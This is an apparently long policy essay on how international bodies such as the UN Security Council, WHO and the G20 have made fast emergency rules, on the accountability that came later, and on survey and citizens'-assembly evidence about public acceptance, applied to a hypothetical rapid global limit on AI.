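*Governing with Limited Learning Capacity?* (Kuo 2024) argues that the UN Security Council was not suited to making general law. The Charter's drafters put speed ahead of representation so that the Council could respond quickly. This suits an order to stop an invasion, which can lapse when the invasion ends, but making general law requires knowledge of many different countries. Rules on freezing accounts, for example, may do most harm in countries where families depend on money from relatives abroad, and a body that includes those countries is more likely to notice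 this before it votes.

The burden fell unevenly. According to Kreuder-Sonnen, the United States did not have to change anything, because the resolution essentially exported US legislation, and China and Russia had to change little. Weaker Western democracies tightened their security laws at the expense of constitutional rights. The consequences were worst in smaller developing countries, where governments used the new requirements to suppress domestic opponents. Those governments share the blame, but the Council had given them an excuse that other countries found hard to criticise.

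Resolution 1373 is still in force after 25 years. Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto its repeal. If the resolution had included a sunset clause, any one of them could have ended it by vetoing its renewal, but states outside the Council would still have had no vote.

### What seven more months changed

In September 2003, President George W. Bush asked the UN Security Council for a resolution to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. The Council adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004, seven months later. The permanent members worked on early drafts in private, but the Council then held an open debate in which other governments could speak.

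Many of them objected, including Brazil, India and Pakistan. They argued that the Charter gave the Council no authority to legislate, and that one body should not both make rules and enforce them. Supporters replied that such weapons in terrorists' hands were the greatest danger to mankind. Kreuder-Sonnen recounts in E-International Relations' *International Organizations’ Emergency Powers* that supporters dismissed the objections as "legal niceties". The critics won a few changes to the wording and structure, and the Council then adopted the resolution unanimously.

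With the extra time, outsiders got a hearing and their reasons went on the public record, which is more than they got in 2001, but they had very little power over the text. By 2014, the Council's power to make such rules, which had looked extraordinary in 2001, had become ordinary. Kreuder-Sonnen found hardly any criticism outside universities when the Council made similar rules that year about people travelling to fight for Islamic State.

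Resolution 1540 also shows the limits of a sunset clause. The duties it placed on states had no end date, but the committee that monitored them had a two-year mandate. The Council renewed the mandate for two years, then three, then ten, and the current one lasts until 2032. The expiry dates made the Council return to the subject, but the committee's supporters controlled every renewal vote.

### The blacklists

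When the Council's sanctions committee blacklisted someone as an associate of the Taliban or al-Qaida, every state had to freeze that person's assets and block their travel. The list dated from 1999 and grew quickly after September 2001. People on it had no right to see the evidence against them and could not appeal to any court or tribunal at the UN. In 2009 a Canadian court compared the system to Kafka's novel *The Trial*.

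Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, was put on the Security Council's sanctions list in October 2001. He could not sue the Council, so he challenged the EU regulation that froze his assets in Europe. In September 2008 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in his favour, because nobody had given him the evidence or a chance to answer it. The judges reviewed only the EU's own law and claimed no authority over the Council, but European governments could not carry out the Council's order without that law. The EU then sent Kadi a short summary of reasons and kept his assets frozen, and its courts ruled for him again in 2010 and 2013.

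Meanwhile the Council had begun to make concessions. In December 2009 it created an Ombudsperson, an independent official who examines requests for removal from the list. At first the Ombudsperson could only report to the sanctions committee. Since June 2011, the Ombudsperson's recommendation to remove someone has taken effect unless the whole committee votes to keep the name or a member refers the case to the full Council. Kadi came off the list in October 2012, after 11 years.

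It took eight years to set up an independent review and ten for it to have much force. The review still covers only the list for al-Qaida and Islamic State, and people on the Security Council's other sanctions lists have a weaker procedure. The Security Council made the reform under outside pressure. Campaign groups had complained for years, and a group of sympathetic governments and the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly joined them. Kreuder-Sonnen considers the European court the most important critic because, unlike the others, it could stop a large group of rich countries from complying.

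### The financial crisis of 2008

In finance, the fast decisions came from bodies with no formal power over most of the countries they affected. When banks stopped lending to one another in the autumn of 2008, central banks and finance ministries provided emergency loans and guarantees within days. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, also chose which foreign central banks could borrow dollars from it directly. In October it added Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Singapore to a list that had included only rich countries. Most developing countries were never added, and those that ran short of dollars had to apply to the IMF.

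Leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, met for the first time that November. In April 2009 they created the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation, to succeed a weaker forum. Its standards are not legally binding, so every state could formally refuse them. But Wilkinson and colleagues point out that poorer countries hit by the crisis had little influence on the new rules, and that those outside the negotiations had the results imposed on them.

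One of the new arrangements did allow for regular revision. The Board publishes a list, based on a scoring method, of banks whose failure would endanger the whole system. A bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital. Regulators update the list every year, so the rule can follow changes in the banking system without a new summit.

The G20 also promised to make the institutions fairer. In September 2009 its leaders agreed to move at least 5 per cent of IMF quota shares, which largely determine votes, to emerging and developing economies that had too few. IMF members settled the details in December 2010, but the United States had enough votes to block the change, and Congress did not approve it until December 2015. The reform took effect in January 2016, more than six years after the promise, whereas the emergency loans of 2008 had not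 needed approval from the countries they left out.

### Three alarms at the World Health Organization

Until 2005, WHO staff could not publish information about an outbreak unless the government concerned approved it. They ignored this limit in 2003, when a new lung disease called SARS spread from China. The director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, declared it a worldwide threat. In April, WHO advised travellers to stay away from Hong Kong and the Chinese province of Guangdong, and later added other areas, including some in Canada. No member state had authorised WHO to issue such warnings, and China objected strongly.

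SARS infected 8,096 people and killed 774 before it stopped spreading, and most governments thought WHO had done well. In 2005 its members rewrote the International Health Regulations, the treaty rules on outbreaks, to give the director-general legal power to declare an international health emergency after consulting a committee of experts. This is the clearest example here of people endorsing an emergency power afterwards, since every member state, including China and Canada, had a vote. The success they were rewarding may have been partly luck. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen (2014) observe in *WHO decides on the exception?* that SARS was not highly contagious.

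The next emergency damaged WHO's reputation. In April 2009 a new director-general, Margaret Chan, declared an emergency over swine flu. WHO kept the names of her expert advisers secret, apart from the chair's, to protect them from outside pressure. In early May it removed severe illness from its published criteria for a pandemic, without public discussion, and on 11 June it declared a pandemic. Twenty-two European governments had contracts to buy vaccines if a pandemic began, and the declaration directly activated 11 of those contracts. The disease turned out to be no more severe than seasonal flu, and governments left much of the vaccine they had bought unused.

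WHO published its advisers' names only in August 2010, and some turned out to have ties to drug companies that had profited. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly had already criticised the secrecy after an inquiry. WHO's own reviewers, who reported in 2011, found no direct evidence that industry had influenced the decisions, but they agreed that WHO had handled conflicts of interest badly and should not have hidden the names. The director-general had appointed both them and the original advisers, which made it easier to doubt their independence. But they held public sessions and heard from outside critics.

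Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen use this case to describe an "emergency trap". A body takes extra powers in one crisis, and its members then make those powers permanent. The next time a possible threat appears, declaring an emergency is easier, and officials with the power to do so feel pressure to use it. The new declaration makes further ones seem normal. To weaken this cycle, Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen suggest separating two decisions that the health regulations give to the same person. For example, a group of member states could decide whether an emergency exists, and WHO's staff could then decide what to recommend.

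Later events fit the trap less well. Critics accused WHO of reacting too slowly to Ebola in 2014. When its emergency committee first met about the new coronavirus, on 22 and 23 January 2020, the members disagreed. Several thought it was too early to declare an emergency, and some disliked having to choose between a full alarm and no alarm. The committee met again a week later, and the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency on 30 January. By then, confirmed cases had risen from fewer than 600 to nearly 8,000, partly because testing had caught up. An independent panel concluded in 2021 that WHO could have declared the emergency at the first meeting.

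The criticism over swine flu may have made officials more cautious, but the dates alone cannot prove that. They do show that a body with an emergency power can hesitate to use it.

Heath's *Global Emergency Power in the Age of Ebola* (2016) explains why disagreements like the one in January 2020 are hard to settle. Scientists can estimate how fast a disease is spreading, but it is a political question whether the situation justifies extraordinary powers or whether a travel warning is worth the economic damage. WHO bases its authority mainly on expertise, so critics can attack a decision as bad science if politics influenced it, or as undemocratic if experts made it alone.

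Heath also doubts that ordinary legal limits would help much. An international organisation may use only the powers its members have granted, but members have to grant emergency powers in broad terms because they cannot predict the emergency. Principles such as proportionality are also easily interpreted loosely when people are frightened. Heath still sees a use for law, but he would put more effort into designing how decisions get made, and proposes three principles: "managed decentralization, epistemic openness, and forced dissent". Forced dissent would have suited the swine flu committee, whose members advised in secret while outside experts were already questioning how severe the disease was.

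WHO's members agreed in June 2024 to change the health regulations, and the changes took effect in September 2025. They added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", but no lower one for uncertain cases, and the director-general still makes the final decision. The changes applied automatically to states that did not object in time, but the United States rejected them.

### How long accountability took

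| Emergency decision | Check promised at the time | What arrived | Delay | Who forced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1373, 2001 | None | No outside check on the Council's power to legislate | 25 years so far | Objecting states tried in 2004 and failed |
| Blacklists, expanded in 2001 | None | An Ombudsperson, with more power from 2011 | 8 to 10 years | Courts, campaigners and some governments |
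| SARS warnings, 2003 | None | A vote by all members on new regulations | 2 years | WHO and its members, already discussing reform |
| Financial rescue, 2008 | More IMF votes for emerging economies, promised in 2009 | The new votes | Over 6 years from the promise | Emerging economies pressed; the US Congress held it up |
| Swine flu, 2009 | A review of the regulations, due by 2012 | A critical review and the advisers' names | About 2 years | Journalists and European parliamentarians |
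| Covid-19, 2020 | Review under the existing regulations | An independent report, then amended regulations | 1 year for the report, over 5 for the amendments | Member states |

In half of these cases, nobody had promised any accountability. The swine flu review met a deadline that the health regulations had set before the emergency began, and parliamentary pressure made it more thorough. The IMF reform also began with a clear promise, but it needed the approval of the country that had the most to lose from it.

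The type of accountability matters as much as the delay. The reviews of WHO gave outsiders information and sometimes led to new standards. Only the European court imposed anything like a sanction, by refusing to let the EU apply the Council's order. If an AI limit depended on governments to enforce it, a national court might be able to block enforcement in the same way, at least where courts are independent.

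### Why some powers last and others shrink

Kreuder-Sonnen's book compares six cases, two each from the Security Council, WHO and the EU, four of which appear above. The Council kept its power to legislate but had to limit its blacklists. WHO's members made its SARS powers permanent, though it accepted restrictions after swine flu. In a 2019 article, Kreuder-Sonnen found that the euro crisis bailout arrangements were well on the way to becoming permanent.

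His explanation starts with a struggle between those who gained from an emergency power and those who lost. Both sides argue about whether its benefits justify its costs. Who wins depends mainly on which arguments sound credible to others, and three conditions affect this:

- People still feel that they are in a crisis, which makes the power seem necessary.
- The measures appear to have worked.
- The measures violate widely accepted rights of individuals, which makes the costs seem excessive.

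The first two help those who want to keep the power, and the third helps their opponents.

The same powerful states wanted to keep the powers at issue in both Security Council cases, so their strength cannot explain why they succeeded in only one. In 2004 fear of terrorism was still high, and the new laws interfered mainly with state sovereignty, an objection that won little sympathy beyond the governments making it. From 2006 to 2012 that fear was weaker, and opponents of the blacklists could point to individuals whom the Council had punished without a hearing. The WHO cases fit the same pattern, since the organization's measures against SARS seemed to work and its response to swine flu seemed excessive.

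A rival explanation is that Kadi had a court to go to and the states that opposed Resolution 1540 did not, but a court alone is not enough. In 2012 the same Court of Justice upheld the euro area's permanent bailout fund in the middle of the crisis, and Kreuder-Sonnen thinks public and political pressure influenced it. Its first Kadi ruling came seven years after the attacks. Judges seem more willing to challenge an emergency power when the emergency feels distant. This supports Kreuder-Sonnen's argument about fear, but it also means that courts may help least during an emergency, when people most need them.

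Jonathan White is less hopeful about reversal. In Heupel, Koenig-Archibugi and colleagues (2021), *Emergency Politics After Globalization*, contributors discuss his account of the EU, in which emergency rule is spread among many institutions and no single ruler declares an exception. White sees this as part of a longer shift of power towards executives. This arrangement makes accountability harder, because each institution can say that another made the decision or that events forced it. It can also help populists, who offer voters alternatives when officials say there are none.

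One of the contributors, Astrid Séville, points to Germany's handling of Covid-19 as a more encouraging example. The government restricted basic rights, but did so under an existing law on infections, and courts sometimes ruled against it. She attributes this resilience partly to a strong constitution and independent courts. International bodies mostly lack both, so her example is better evidence of what could restrain them than of what already does.

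Kuo asks whether these bodies learn from emergencies at all. States learn through democratic debate and the work of their administrations. International organisations have much less of either, and tend to apply the methods they already know. He thinks the IMF did this in the euro crisis, when its experts responded to a sudden emergency with long-term budget reforms. He sees no easy remedy, because an organisation would need something like a state's constitution to learn as a state does, and the world has no political community to support one.

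The record is a little better than Kuo suggests. The Security Council created an Ombudsperson, and WHO rewrote its rules after SARS, swine flu and Covid-19. But outsiders forced the Security Council to make its change, and WHO's rewritten rules still left the final decision with one official. Such reforms also take years, so they could improve the response to a second AI emergency but would do little for people harmed by a mistake in the first.

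### Four conditions for a successful response

In their comparison of three crises for the think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson and colleagues credit the response of 2008 with meeting four conditions at once:

- The crisis harmed all the major powers in similar ways.
- Capable institutions already existed.
- People understood what was causing the harm.
- A few bodies had the authority to act.

WannaCry, a malicious program, met some of these conditions. It spread in May 2017 and infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain's health service had to cancel appointments and operations. Technical experts shared information informally, and one researcher stopped the spread by buying an internet address. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks, but little new international governance followed, because no international body was responsible for the problem.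 During Covid-19, governments disagreed about the facts and blamed one another, and WHO was too weak to coordinate them.

The other cases in this section suggest that the first condition, equal harm, is not necessary for a fast global rule. The attacks of September 2001 struck one major power, which then used its influence to bind all other states. SARS hurt China, Hong Kong and Canada far more than most countries, yet WHO's members strengthened its powers within two years. Equal harm may matter more when several powerful states have to agree on something costly, as they did in 2008.

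These are also conditions for effective action, which differs from legitimate action. Resolution 1373 came from an existing institution with concentrated authority, and it has lasted. By that measure it was a great success, even though its makers consulted hardly anyone and have never had to answer for it. The paper notes part of this problem in the treatment of poorer countries after 2008.

### How far a few cases can go

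A few cases can disprove sweeping claims. The Security Council gave up part of its control over the blacklists, so international bodies do not always keep their emergency powers. Resolution 1373 shows that they do not reliably return them either. Close study of a single case can also show how something happened, such as how Kadi's lawsuit led to the Ombudsperson.

We cannot estimate from these cases how likely an emergency power is to last. In the four Security Council and WHO cases, the body kept its new power twice and lost part of it twice. Even if these were a random sample, the share of powers that last could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 93 per cent. The cases are also not independent. The powers WHO used against swine flu existed because of SARS, and Resolution 1540 built on Resolution 1373.

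Kreuder-Sonnen chose the cases in his 2019 article to show that emergency rule occurs in very different organisations, and he leaves open when it occurs and how to prevent it from becoming permanent. His later explanation fits the outcomes well, but he already knew those outcomes when he developed it. People also tend to judge whether an argument was credible by whether it won. A fairer test would be to measure public fear and the severity of the harm to rights early in the next emergency, predict whether the emergency power will last, and later check the prediction.

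A list of emergency powers is selective in the same way as a list of fast treaties. It leaves out the crises in which no organisation took new authority, including those in which one acted within its normal rules. Those cases might show that a body with well-designed ordinary powers seldom needs extraordinary ones, but nobody has yet compared enough of them to know.

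## What surveys and experiments show about acceptance of fast decisions

Whether an emergency power lasts seems to depend partly on whether people think it worked and treated individuals fairly. Case histories cannot show how much each belief matters, because results, procedure and public fear all change together in a real crisis. In survey experiments, researchers instead describe an international organisation to thousands of people, randomly vary one detail at a time, and compare how much confidence people express. This evidence of sociological legitimacy comes mostly from research groups in Sweden and Switzerland.

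### The value of responding on time

*Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) reports an online survey of 5,721 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States in autumn 2016. Participants rated their confidence in the UN and the IMF from 0 to 10. All except a control group first read one favourable sentence about the organisation. The researchers repeated this for the UN's work on military conflict and climate change, and for the IMF's work on the economy. The table shows the average effects.

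| What the sentence told people | Type of quality | Rise in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| It strengthens democracy in the countries affected | Performance | 0.53 |
| It responds on time | Procedure | 0.46 |
| It holds its meetings in public | Procedure | 0.43 |
| Its actions benefit everyone equally | Performance | 0.38 |
| Its actions are effective | Performance | 0.37 |
| All countries have an equal say | Procedure | 0.26 |

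All six effects are statistically significant. A rise of half a point is large for a one-sentence treatment. It is about the same size as the gap in confidence between the UN Security Council and the IMF in the control group.

Of these sentences, "responds on time" comes closest to describing speed, and it raised confidence about as much as public meetings did. Its effect was slightly larger than that of "effective", but the margins of error overlap heavily (roughly 0.26 to 0.66 for timeliness and 0.17 to 0.57 for effectiveness), so the experiment does not show that people prefer promptness to results. When the three fields are analysed separately, timeliness had a significant effect only for the IMF.

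The sentence also didn't mention what might be given up to be on time. Most people would have more confidence in a court that ruled promptly, but they might not accept faster trials if defendants had no lawyer. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg tested each quality separately and point out that a bad assessment of one quality might cancel a good assessment of another.

Five of the six sentences raised confidence in the IMF, two raised confidence in the UN's work on conflict, and none had a significant effect for climate change. The researchers suggest that people may demand more of organisations with more power over states, and the IMF has far more than the UN's climate body. Another possible explanation they give is that people know less about the IMF, so new information affects them more. If either explanation is right, opinion of a new body with power to stop AI projects would probably be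 easy to raise or lower.

### Adding up procedure and results

Scholars of the EU disagree about whether good results can make up for poor participation. Experiments can at least show whether the public treats good results and participation as interchangeable.

Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023), in *Communication about Authority and Purpose*, ran a conjoint experiment, which varies many features at once. In May 2019 they showed 2,044 Germans and 2,048 Americans four pairs of invented organisations with randomly chosen features and asked them to rate their confidence in each from 1 to 9.

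| Change in the description | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| From only powerful countries having a say to citizens having a say | +0.63 | +0.55 |
| From confidential to public decision-making | +0.46 | +0.46 |
| From benefiting some countries more to benefiting all equally | +0.37 | +0.32 |
| From solving few important problems to solving most | +0.39 | +0.29 |
| From limited to extensive power over members | −0.18 | −0.22 |

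One organisation might decide in secret and let only powerful countries speak, but solve most important problems and benefit everyone equally. Another might be open and give citizens a say, but solve few problems and favour some countries. If we add up the American figures, the first gains 0.61 from its results and loses 1.01 from its procedure, so it ends up 0.40 behind. In Germany it ends up about 0.32 behind. In both countries, its better results make up for more than half of the procedural loss.

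These sums are rough. Dellmuth and Tallberg predicted a difference of about 1.7 points between the least and most attractive organisations, which is less than the sum of the separate effects. The comparison also depends on the wording, because "solves most important problems" is a mild way to describe preventing a catastrophe. A stronger phrase might have closed the gap in this comparison.

Simple addition also assumes that people judge results the same way whatever the procedure. Three survey experiments on cross-border air pollution in Europe tested this assumption, with about 3,000 respondents each in Germany and Britain. Both procedure and outcomes affected support for cooperation. People were less tolerant of a poor outcome when the procedure was also poor, but the prospect of a good outcome hardly changed how they judged the procedure.

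That asymmetry is a problem for governments that need to act quickly. Promising good results seems to do little to make people less concerned about who took part, and a poor procedure leaves the public less patient if the rule disappoints. However, air pollution is a slow problem, and people may be more forgiving about procedure when they expect harm within weeks.

An organisation's purpose also affected people's confidence in it. In Dellmuth and Tallberg's experiment, Germans rated an organisation 0.40 lower if it promoted free trade than if it ensured peace and security. For Americans the gap was 0.18. Americans also rated an organisation 0.31 lower if it fought climate change. Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to several purposes. An AI limit presented as a security measure might therefore start with more support than the same limit presented as a trade rule.

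### Outsiders in the delegation

Governments cannot give every citizen a say in two weeks, but they can add a few outsiders to a delegation in an afternoon. Most of the evidence on whether the public cares about such additions comes from climate negotiations. *More Democratic Legitimacy through Civil Society Involvement in the UNFCCC Negotiations?* (Climate Policy Journal, 2013) describes an experiment in which researchers showed people an invented national delegation to a UN climate conference. One version contained only government officials, while the other also included representatives of an environmental group, a scientific institution and a business association.

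*Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance* (Bernauer and Gampfer, 2013) found that including civil society groups raised popular legitimacy and excluding them lowered it. People favoured environmental groups and scientists, but not business. Changing whether groups were included had a larger effect than whether they were included in the first place, so an organisation that normally admits observers but shuts them out in an emergency may lose more support than one that never admitted them. By that reasoning, the UN would lose more support by holding a closed meeting on AI than a new group of five governments would, even though the UN's meeting might include far more countries.

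The reasons people want outsiders involved are less clear. Before asking about involvement, the researchers told one group of respondents that negotiations should be transparent and representative, told a second that negotiations should be effective, and told a third neither. The three groups gave similar answers. Climate Policy Journal takes this to mean that people want civil society involved, but not necessarily to make negotiations more transparent, representative or effective. If so, adding a scientist to a delegation could raise public confidence even if officials ignored the scientist's advice.

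### Critics and defenders

People usually learn how a global rule was made from politicians, campaigners and the organisation itself, rather than from the rule's text. Dellmuth and Tallberg (2020), in *Elite communication and the popular legitimacy of international organizations*, tested the effect of such messages on almost 10,000 people in three countries. Criticism changed opinion more than praise did, and whether the message was about procedure or performance made little difference.

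This puts the makers of a hurried rule at a disadvantage, because critics can immediately point to the countries left out, while evidence that the rule worked may take months to emerge.

Ghassim's *Effects of Self-Legitimation and Delegitimation on Public Attitudes toward International Organizations* reports a worldwide experiment in which organisations' statements in their own favour, and their reforms, did not raise public support by themselves. They were generally effective at neutralising attacks by governments and protesters, although those attacks had only limited effects to begin with. Publishing the reasons for an AI limit is therefore unlikely to raise public support by itself, but it would give governments an answer if someone attacks the limit.

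### Citizens, leaders and the WHO

Experiments measure changes in confidence. To measure how much people start with, the Swedish research programme Legitimacy in Global Governance ran parallel surveys of citizens and leaders in 2017–19. *Citizens, Elites, and the Legitimacy of Global Governance* (Dellmuth et al., 2022) reports the results for six organisations, including the WHO, in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States. Leaders in politics, business, the media and other fields had moderately high confidence on average, and the public was decidedly more sceptical. The gap appeared for all six organisations and in four of the five countries.

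Ministers with two weeks to gauge opinion will mostly call other leaders, who are the most likely to approve. They could then easily overestimate how well the public will receive the result.

Dellmuth and colleagues also found that trust in political institutions at home had the most influence on confidence in global bodies. This makes acceptance of a global rule hard to interpret. If most people in one country approved of an AI limit and people in another were angry about it, the difference might reflect what they think of their own governments more than anything the negotiators did.

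Public approval may still hold up better than talk of crisis implies. Tallberg, Bäckstrand and colleagues (2023), in *Global Governance*, conclude that average public confidence in international organisations is slightly higher than in national governments and shows little sign of a general decline. They also find that leaders and citizens differ in their attitudes to both international organisations and national governments, by a similar amount, so the gap is not unique to global bodies.

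The officials of excluded states matter more for compliance than the general public. *Explaining Elite Perceptions of Legitimacy in Global Governance* (Verhaegen, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) surveyed 728 leaders about the IMF, the Security Council and the UN climate body. Leaders who considered an organisation democratic, effective and fair tended to consider it legitimate, as did those who thought it benefited their country. Whether they thought their country influenced its decisions mattered only for political leaders' views of the climate body.

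These leaders were judging organisations in which most of their countries already had some formal place, so the survey does not establish that excluded governments will accept a beneficial rule handed to them as a finished text. It also shows only that the beliefs are correlated. A minister who already approves of the IMF may call it fair for that reason.

Covid-19 allowed a rare comparison of confidence in the WHO before and after a real emergency, and confidence fell. The odds that a man expressed confidence in the organisation dropped to 0.47 times their earlier level, and the odds for a woman dropped to 0.62 times. If 60 per cent of each group had expressed confidence beforehand, about 41 per cent of men and 48 per cent of women would have done so afterwards. *Maailman terveysjärjestön legitimiteetti ja legitimiteettikriisit COVID-19-pandemian valossa* (Ketola, 2024), a Finnish review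 of the WHO's legitimacy crises, describes the one during Covid-19 as historically strong.

We can't tell from this fall in confidence whether people thought the WHO had acted too fast or too slowly. Some blamed it for waiting a week to declare an emergency, others disliked the restrictions that followed, and the American president was attacking it in public, so confidence might have fallen even if the declaration had been perfectly timed.

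The fall also did not stop governments from strengthening the WHO's rules in 2024. This fits the findings of Sommerer, Agné and colleagues in *Global Legitimacy Crises*, which examined 32 international organisations between 1985 and 2020. More often than not, an organisation became stronger after a legitimacy crisis. Losing public confidence may push governments to repair an organisation, though they can do so in ways that suit themselves.

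### What the answers leave out

In all the experiments above, people react to a few words about organisations they seldom think about. This resembles how most people would first hear about an AI limit, but it is a poor guide to what they would think after a month of argument, or after losing a job because of the limit. Surveys that follow the same citizens for several years would help, but *Public opinion and international organizations*, the introduction to a recent collection of research, describes such studies as rare.

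Some samples also leave out people who matter for this question. The conjoint experiment covered only Germany and the United States, which are more likely than most countries to take part in writing global rules. The 2016 survey included the Philippines and South Africa, but it ran online when only a little over 40 per cent of Filipinos and 50 per cent of South Africans used the internet.

"Confidence" is also an imprecise measure. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg defend it as a common and neutral way to ask about legitimacy, since the word does not refer to democracy, fairness or effectiveness. But someone can be confident that five governments will handle an AI danger competently and still deny that those governments have any right to give orders to the rest of the world.

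Approval is also different from compliance. People can express confidence without giving anything up, whereas obeying an AI limit might mean closing a profitable laboratory. *The Financial Consequences of International Organization Legitimacy*, by Chang, Heinzel and Nielson, reports a global field experiment on whether legitimacy affects public donations to international organisations, which is a step towards measuring behaviour. But donors decide only about their own money, and compliance with global rules is up to governments.

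A survey experiment with more than 900 officials of 35 international organisations gives more direct evidence on governments. The officials thought that fair decision-making procedures and tough penalties did more than stronger monitoring to make member states comply. They observe compliance closely, but these are their opinions of what works, and they have an interest in believing that their own procedures matter.

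Even lasting approval would not establish a right to rule. In the 2016 experiment, reading favourable but hypothetical sentences raised people's confidence without any change in what the UN or the IMF did.

Ghassim's *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit* reports surveys of around 42,000 people in 17 countries between 2018 and 2021. Most respondents did not consider global governance highly undemocratic, although many scholars do. The scholars may be applying too strict a standard, or the public may not know who holds a veto. Survey results cannot show which explanation is right, because that depends on what standard global bodies ought to meet.

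### An experiment on speed

None of the experiments described here varied how long a decision took. The phrase "responds on time" implies that the speed was appropriate, which is what people would dispute about a two-week AI limit. A poll that asked only whether people support an international agreement on AI would not help much either, because respondents would have to imagine who wrote it, how quickly and why.

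A better experiment would describe a global limit on AI and separately vary how long governments took to decide and how long they had before the danger arrived. The average ratings below, on a scale from 0 to 10, are invented to show why both matter.

| | Decided in two weeks | Decided in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Danger expected within a month | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Danger expected in five years | 4.8 | 5.6 |
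| Average | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Speed raises acceptance by 0.8 when the danger is close and lowers it by 0.8 when the danger is distant, so the averages show no effect.

Detecting such a pattern takes many respondents, because a difference between two differences is harder to measure than a single difference. If each person gave one rating and the ratings had a standard deviation of 2.7, researchers would need about 1,400 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that speed changes average confidence by 0.4. For the same chance of detecting that a close danger changes the effect of speed by 0.4, they would need about 5,700 people, roughly the whole 2016 sample.

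The descriptions should also vary who wrote the limit. Otherwise people will assume that a fast decision came from a small group, and researchers will mistake a dislike of exclusion for a dislike of speed. Other versions could add an expiry date, or say that experts from countries outside the talks have confirmed the danger. Researchers should recruit respondents mainly from those countries and ask whether their own government should comply if complying cost jobs at home.

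Researchers could return to the same people months later, tell half of them that the danger had proved real and the other half that it had been a false alarm, and ask again. If a false alarm damaged confidence in a limit much less when the limit had an expiry date, governments would have a practical as well as a moral reason to include one.

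## Faster ways to consult the public, before and after a decision

Members of a citizens' assembly study a subject before they give their views, unlike most people who answer surveys. Organisers choose them by lottery so that the group resembles the wider population, give them evidence and experts to question, and ask them for recommendations. Governments with two weeks to write a limit on AI would need to know how fast an assembly can work, and how much of the work could happen before the emergency or after the decision.

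### Two assemblies against the clock

The Global Assembly, the first citizens' assembly drawn from the whole world, met online from 7 October to 18 December 2021 to discuss climate change. To choose its 100 members, the organisers used population data to pick 100 places, weighted towards those where more people live. In each place a local organisation found candidates by knocking on doors and approaching people in the street, and the organisers then balanced the pool by age, gender, education and views on climate change (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). According to Democracy International's *Global Assembly*, 60 members came from Asia and 17 from Africa, and 70 earned ten dollars a day or less.

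The Global Assembly's members deliberated for 68 hours, which would fit into ten days at seven hours a day. Spreading the hours over 11 weeks probably made it easier for people with jobs, poor internet connections or no English to take part. Even so, the Assembly's published process plans mention a support team of more than 50 people.

The Global Assembly's members published a first statement on 1 November, after 25 days, according to *Global Assembly demands climate action*. This was in time for COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow, but the assembly's last session took place five weeks after COP26 ended. The governments in Glasgow had no duty to respond. Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023), in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, credit the assembly with "significant first steps" towards a role in climate governance, which is much less than changing a decision.

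Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (moda) moved faster in 2024, though it consulted only one country and used a text-message service that the government already ran. According to moda's official account, *"Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity" Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*, seven experts met on 6 February to advise on the briefing materials. The organisers sent 200,000 texts to random numbers, received 1,760 valid replies, and selected people to match the population by gender, age and region. On the afternoon of 23 March, 447 people deliberated online in 44 groups. Large technology companies discussed the results at a meeting on 17 April, ten weeks after the experts met.

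The effect of the Taiwanese assembly is harder to determine. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, has described the assembly as a response to fraudulent online advertisements. In Tang's account, 85 per cent of the assembly agreed on a package of proposals, several parties supported the package in the legislature, and advertisements impersonating people fell by 94 per cent within a year. Tang's website, *Cyber Ambassador Taiwan*, lists the main proposals, which included making platforms liable for losses from unsolicited deepfakes.

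The ministry claimed less for the assembly. It had set four questions about how large platforms should protect the integrity of information, none of them specifically about fraud. It linked the results only loosely to an anti-fraud bill that the cabinet had recently proposed, and called them a reference for policy. The law may well have reduced the advertisements, but how much the assembly contributed is uncertain.

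The survey results also show how little people can settle in an afternoon. Afterwards, 85 per cent of participants agreed that platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity, and 86 per cent agreed that the government should. At least 71 per cent must therefore have agreed with both. Support for suspending AI systems that broke the standards fell by about seven points, to 83.5 per cent, so discussion made some people more cautious. But participants didn't have to choose between two incompatible answers, as negotiators often do.

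### What AI speeds up

AI has already shortened two steps of consultation, one of which is summarising what people said. In Taiwan, a language model combined all the groups' proposals on the same day, a job that Tang says usually takes human facilitators a week. Saving six days would shorten a two-week process by almost half, though it would matter little in a ten-week one.

The other step is asking people in the first place. *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, by the political theorist Hélène Landemore (August 2026), describes how Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used an AI interviewer in 2025 to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week. They were asked how they used AI and what they hoped for from it. In May 2026 California opened a consultation on AI and work to all its residents, an example of what Tang calls "broad listening" in a discussion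 published by archive.tw (2026).

| | Global Assembly, 2021 | Taiwan, 2024 | Anthropic's interviews, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | About 100 | 447 | Nearly 81,000 |
| How chosen | Lottery of places, then a balanced selection of residents | Random texts, then a balanced selection | Users of one company's product |
| Discussion with other participants | 68 hours | One afternoon | None |
| Time | 11 weeks of sessions, after recruitment | 6½ weeks from expert meeting to deliberation | One week of interviews |
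| Link to a decision | Statement presented at COP26 | Advice to a ministry | Anthropic did not open its next set of principles for Claude to users |

The interviews were quick partly because participants didn't have to discuss the issues with each other. Negotiators could learn from them what worries people in Kenya or Peru, but not what those people would accept after hearing opposing arguments. Meta's forums come closer to fast deliberation on a large scale. In 2022, almost 6,500 people from 32 countries met in small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality.

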